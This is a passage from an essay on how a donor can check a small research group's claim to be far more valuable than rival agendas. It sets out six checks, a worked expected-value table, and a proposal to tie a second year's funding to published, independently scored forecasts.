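1. Ask the camp what weight it gives each of the main rival agendas, relative to its own. "Almost none" could mean 0 or 0.1, and the camp looks six times as valuable at 0.
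2. Ask for the test that rivals fail. Have somebody outside both camps apply it to the camp's own work, along with a test that a rival chooses.
3. Send the camp's description of two rival agendas to people who work on them, and ask what is missing. This is quicker than a full ideological Turing test and should catch the worst errors.
4. Compare the camp's headcount with a public list such as the one by Arb Research, bearing in mind that it mostly captures work people can already write papers about.
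5. Ask the camp and a rival for probabilities on the same five results within two years, some from each agenda. Publish the answers and arrange for someone else to score them.
6. Replace the camp's single weight with a range, and give each value a probability. The range should include the possibility that the camp's own work is the worse of the two.

After these checks, the donor might arrive at the following figures. The third column uses the earlier formula, 1000/(20 + 980r), where r is the weight of rivals' work relative to the camp's.

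| Weight of rivals' work relative to the camp's | Donor's probability | Value of one more camp member, compared with a typical newcomer to the field | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 8.5 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| *Total* | 100% | | 4.5 |

The right average to use is that of the values in the third column, not the weights. The average weight is about 3.4, which would make the camp look much worse than an ordinary investment. The average value makes it look 4.5 times as good as one, because the camp would be worth so much if its claim were true.

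More than half of that 4.5 comes from the first row, which the donor gave only a 5% chance. This row also needs its own estimate of solvability, based only on what the camp's 20 people have achieved. If that estimate makes each doubling of effort worth a tenth of what the donor assumed, the row contributes 0.25 instead of 2.5, and the total falls to about 2.2.

On these numbers, funding the camp is still better than spreading the money across the field, but two to five times better instead of 50. The donor might pay for one year and make a second payment depend on the camp publishing its forecasts and letting someone else score them. Making the payment depend on the forecasts coming true would encourage the camp to predict only what it was sure to achieve.
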